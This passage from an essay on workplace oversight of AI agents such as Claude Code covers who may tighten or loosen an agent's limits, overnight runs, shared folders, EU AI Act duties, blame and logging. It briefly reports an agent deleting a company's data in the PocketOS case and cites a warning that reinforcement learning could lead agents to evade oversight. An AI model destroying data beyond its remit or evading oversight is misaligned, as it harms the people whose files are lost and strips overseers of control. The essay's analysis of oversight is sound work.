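Employers also have limited power to remove an agent. Windows Report's *Microsoft Finally Lets IT Admins Remove Copilot From Windows 11* describes a policy, introduced after the April 2026 update, that uninstalls Copilot from managed computers. The policy works only if the employee hasn't used Copilot for 28 days and didn't install it themselves. An employer worried about an agent that staff use every day would need a different control.

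### When the supplier changes a default

Anthropic gave small firms on a Team plan a week's notice, from 7 to 14 August 2026, before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. Enterprise customers had longer so that their administrators could review the change, and Anthropic promised to notify those administrators first.

Enterprise customers are more likely to have someone whose job is to review such changes, but a six-person accountancy firm may hold data just as sensitive. The change would have left in place any default a customer had already chosen, and a firm that small is less likely to have chosen one.

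Suppliers can also tighten limits remotely. Anthropic can temporarily turn off auto mode from its servers, and new sessions that would have used it then start in Manual mode. This is useful if someone discovers a serious flaw in the classifier. It could also leave an unattended job unable to do anything that needs approval, so an employer that depends on overnight runs should plan for it.

### Anyone may tighten, only the party at risk may loosen

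Claude Code's rule about refusals suggests a general principle. Any party may tighten a limit or stop the agent, but only the party that bears the risk may loosen a limit.

The principle treats tightening a limit differently from loosening it because a limit that is too tight usually just delays the work until someone fixes it, while one that is too loose can let an agent destroy the only copy of a file.

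One way to apply the principle is to give each party its own set of permitted actions and let the agent do only what appears in every set:

*permitted actions* = *E* ∩ *M* ∩ *S*

Here *E* is the set of actions the employee permits, *M* the set the employer permits, and *S* the set the supplier permits. An action is allowed only if all three permit it, so any one of them can rule it out by withdrawing permission.

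| Action | Employee | Employer | Supplier | May the agent do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a draft report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Delete old customer records | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reorganise the employee's notes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

An employer that wants the agent to reorganise the notes can't change the employee's "no" in the software, so it has to ask the employee. A manager may still be entitled to instruct the employee to lift the restriction, but the employee then knows about the change and can object or make a copy first.

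The formula differs slightly from the principle because it gives everyone a veto, including people with nothing to lose. If each party refuses whatever makes it nervous, the agent may be unable to do anything useful, and people tend to abandon limits that keep blocking their work. Stopping an agent can also do harm, since a colleague who stops it halfway through posting invoices may leave the accounts worse than if it had finished. Anyone should be able to halt the agent in an emergency, but someone who knows the job should decide what happens next.

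### An employee in a hurry

A sales assistant has 2,000 customer records to correct by Friday and wants to run the agent in bypass mode. The assistant would save time, but the employer and its customers would bear most of the loss if the agent damaged the records, so the assistant should not be able to override the employer's refusal to allow it.

The answer changes if the assistant wants the agent to edit their own draft presentation without asking. The employer still has something at stake because it pays for the hours, but the assistant would have to redo the work and is best placed to judge the risk. Limits on particular folders allow these two requests to be handled differently, which a single setting for the whole machine does not.

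The principle works less well if the employer refuses too readily. The employer sees little of the harm a ban does, while the assistant loses an afternoon. According to Anthropic, the burden of approval prompts was pushing engineers at the payroll company Gusto towards bypassing the checks altogether. An employer that forbids the fast method should offer another that people can tolerate.

Vorwerck reports that engineers at the self-driving company Nuro disliked approval prompts, but the company considered skipping them too dangerous to allow. As a compromise, one engineer, Kai Zhou, built a prototype that automatically approved routine actions, about 90% of them all, and sent anything sensitive to a person. He shelved it when auto mode arrived. Nuro's engineers still forbid the most dangerous commands, such as recursive deletion, in their own settings.

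Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so their experience is weak evidence of how often such arrangements fail. It shows, however, that employees sometimes tighten limits voluntarily.

### An agent that works all night

Zhou once chose to run an agent from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m., and it left him three pull requests. Suppose instead that an employer wants to run an agent overnight on an accountant's computer, which holds the accountant's half-finished reconciliation and a few private letters.

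The employer can reasonably accept the risk to its own data, and probably to the reconciliation, since it pays for the work. It can't accept the risk to the letters on the accountant's behalf. Under the principle, the accountant could put those folders off limits, but an employer that recognizes only its own rules could override that.

Employers have a decent argument for being allowed to do this. A standard overnight job is hard to maintain if every machine has different rules, and one employee's forgotten restriction could stop it. But the employer can get the same consistency by running the job under a separate account or on another machine, with copies of the files it needs. It can then set all the rules, because any losses would be its own.

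An accountant who starts an overnight run can't use the right to stop it while asleep, so they shouldn't count as its overseer until morning. The employer has to either give someone who is awake the alerts and the power to act on them, or accept that the run is unsupervised and limit what the agent can access.

### Colleagues who agreed to nothing

An agent reorganises a shared project folder at one employee's request. The employer has allowed it and the supplier's classifier doesn't flag it. Four colleagues who use the folder every day lose track of their files, and one of them loses a document.

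The formula doesn't work here because the colleagues bear part of the loss but have no settings of their own in the agent's harness. The employee who made the request can't consent for them just because the file permissions allow the change. The employer can decide for them because it is responsible for the shared work, but asking the person who runs the project is much better than relying on a general policy that permits agents.

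Some of Anthropic's customers already apply tighter controls when an agent's work affects other people. Vorwerck writes that Zhou switches to reviewing each action himself when the agent comments on colleagues' code. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, set auto mode not to approve actions that communicate with other people, such as sending emails. A similar restriction would make sense for shared folders.

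Giving agents separate accounts would let the person in charge of a folder admit colleagues but refuse their agents. If an agent runs under an employee's own account, any folder permission given to the employee also applies to the agent.

When several people would bear the loss, an employee who wants to loosen a limit therefore also needs the agreement of all of them or of someone responsible for their interests. Until the employee has that agreement, the agent should only read the shared files or work on a copy.

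### What EU law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act gives some of these rights legal force, but only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, usually the supplier, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to interpret a system's outputs and disregard, override or reverse them. They must also be able to intervene, interrupt the system and halt it safely.

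Article 26 covers deployers, meaning organisations that use the system in their work. An employer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs under its control, suspend use if a serious risk appears, and inform affected workers before using the system at the workplace.

An AI system can become high-risk under the EU AI Act in two ways, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by certain EU product laws, or its intended use can fall into one of the eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education and employment. The paper concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but aren't necessarily high-risk.

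Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Under EU Law*, find that the classification depends on where the agent works, what it does and whose rights it affects. Its internal design matters much less. Their examples include several kinds of office work:

| What the agent does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Writes code, tests it and submits changes | Not normally |
| Screens CVs and ranks candidates | Yes |
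| Processes invoices and reconciles accounts | Not unless it assesses creditworthiness |
| Answers customers and handles refunds | Not unless it feeds into credit or insurance decisions |

A general-purpose agent could be high-risk or not, depending on how it is used. Renaming monthly reports isn't a high-risk use, but ranking CVs probably is. An employer that repurposes an office agent for recruitment could also take on duties that the Act normally places on the provider.

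These duties don't apply yet because the EU postponed them in Regulation 2026/1744, which came into force on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in regulated products. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, already applies to personal data in the files an agent handles, whether or not the agent is high-risk.

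For most agents that edit office files, Articles 14 and 26 won't require the employer to give anyone a stop control, even after 2027. An employer could still use them as a checklist, and Article 26 is particularly useful because it requires the employer to give an overseer authority as well as responsibility.

### Why the Act fits agents badly

Lawmakers drafted the EU's AI Act before agents were in wide use, and the Act does not define "agent". Nannini and colleagues report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically about agents. The OECD, an international policy organisation, has proposed sorting agents by their autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale of impact. This could help a workplace decide which of its agents need the most oversight.

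Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act's oversight duties are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. The Act is based on the assumptions that a system has clear boundaries when it goes into use, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each organisation has a distinct role. All of these assumptions are less reliable for an agent that gains a new tool or default after an update.

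Nannini and colleagues argue that a high-risk agent can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if its behaviour changes during use in ways that nobody can trace. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, could lead an agent to evade oversight.

They advise suppliers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An office could make a short version in an hour. In the shared folder case, a list of affected people made before the agent moved anything would have included the four colleagues.

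### When the overseer takes the blame

An organisation can name a person as overseer without giving them the means to prevent harm. If something goes wrong, that person is on record as having approved the command. Mitchell and colleagues write that users now bear almost all of the burden of oversight, while the mechanisms they would need to do it well are "virtually absent".

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a related "many hands" problem, in which many organisations each control part of an agent and none is clearly responsible for the whole. The PocketOS deletion involved a model from Anthropic, a harness from Cursor, a storage service from Railway and a token that PocketOS had issued. The Act relies heavily on suppliers telling the next organisation in the chain what it needs to know, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the problem. The employee at the end of the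 chain is the easiest to identify, even though they may have had the least information.

Blame should depend on what the reviewer could realistically have done. That includes whether the prompt showed which files would change, whether the reviewer had time to read it, and whether they could refuse without a manager overruling them. If most reviewers would have approved the same command, as Anthropic's 1,053 testers usually did, disciplining the one on duty won't prevent the same mistake from happening again.

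Employees can still answer for choices they controlled, such as installing an unapproved add-on or getting around the employer's settings. This addresses the objection that they will stop being careful if they never answer for the agent's mistakes. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that "you're still responsible for what happens". That seems fair in his case because he can switch off auto mode for sensitive work and verify each call himself. It would be less fair to an employee whose manager insists on auto mode.

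The same reasoning applies to employers and suppliers. An employer that removes a prompt takes on responsibility for the harm the prompt might have prevented. A supplier that loosens a default should be responsible for the resulting harm when customers never chose the setting themselves, at least until it has given them clear notice and time to object. These are moral arguments, and a court might divide liability differently.

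### Logs that also record the employee

An employer needs records of what an agent did, but transcripts also show what the employee typed, when they worked and how often they asked for help. In Anthropic's example of centrally managed settings, an audit script runs after every file edit across the organisation. Employers can also log employees' changes to their local settings files. Magnussen told Vorwerck that letting all 550 Garner Health employees build their own workflows without such data "would be very dangerous".

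The records can also protect employees. Microsoft's *Ignite 2025* (2025) announced a separate identity for agents. Without one, a log might show only that a file disappeared under the employee's account. An employee accused of deleting a folder needs evidence of whether the agent did it as much as the employer does, so employees should be able to see the records about their own sessions.

Claude Code gives employees some say over monitoring. In a terminal session, it asks the employee before accepting an employer's new destination for usage data, but not before applying a setting that only turns tracking off. This is similar to the tighten-or-loosen principle for file access. But an employee who refuses the new destination can't use the program, so their agreement means little if their job requires it.

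An employer can investigate most file damage with a record of the agent's actions and the request that led to them, without ranking staff by how many prompts they approve. To keep investigations separate from staff evaluation, the employer needs to restrict who can read full transcripts, delete them after a set period, and tell employees what the records are for. An AI system used to evaluate employees from their transcripts would probably fall into the Act's high-risk category for employment, even though the file agent itself did not.

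### Rights and parties

In the table below, "law" marks the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which will apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027. These rules don't apply to an ordinary office agent that isn't high-risk. "Practice" marks what Claude Code or Windows offers now, and "argued" marks what follows from the principle and the cases above.

| Right | Employee | Employer | Supplier |
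|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | Practice: can add refusals in Claude Code, unless the employer makes its own rules the only ones. Argued: nobody should cancel a refusal without the employee's knowledge | Practice: sets limits that employees can't loosen. Argued: may loosen them only for its own losses | Practice: chooses the defaults. Argued: gives every customer notice before loosening one |
| Consent | Practice: can switch a Claude Code session to Manual mode; decides on access to personal folders in Windows. Argued: can't consent for colleagues | Practice: can switch off auto mode and bypass mode. Argued: decides for business data and obtains agreement for shared files | Practice: chooses which mode sessions start in |
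| Inspect | Law: as overseer, must be able to interpret outputs. Argued: can see records of their own sessions | Law: keeps the logs under its control. Practice: can collect transcripts and usage data. Argued: doesn't use them to rank staff | Law: builds in logging |
| Undo | Law: as overseer, must be able to reverse outputs. Practice: can restore some files from checkpoints | Argued: keeps copies that the agent can't reach | Law: designs the system so that overseers can reverse outputs |
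| Stop | Law: as overseer, must be able to interrupt the system. Practice: has a stop key | Law: suspends use if a serious risk appears. Practice: can end auto mode in running sessions | Law: provides a way to halt the system safely. Practice: can turn off auto mode remotely |
| Override | Law: as overseer, must be able to disregard or override outputs. Practice: can refuse a call when the harness asks | Law: gives overseers authority, training and support. Argued: doesn't blame them for harm they couldn't prevent | Law: designs the system so that overseers can override it |
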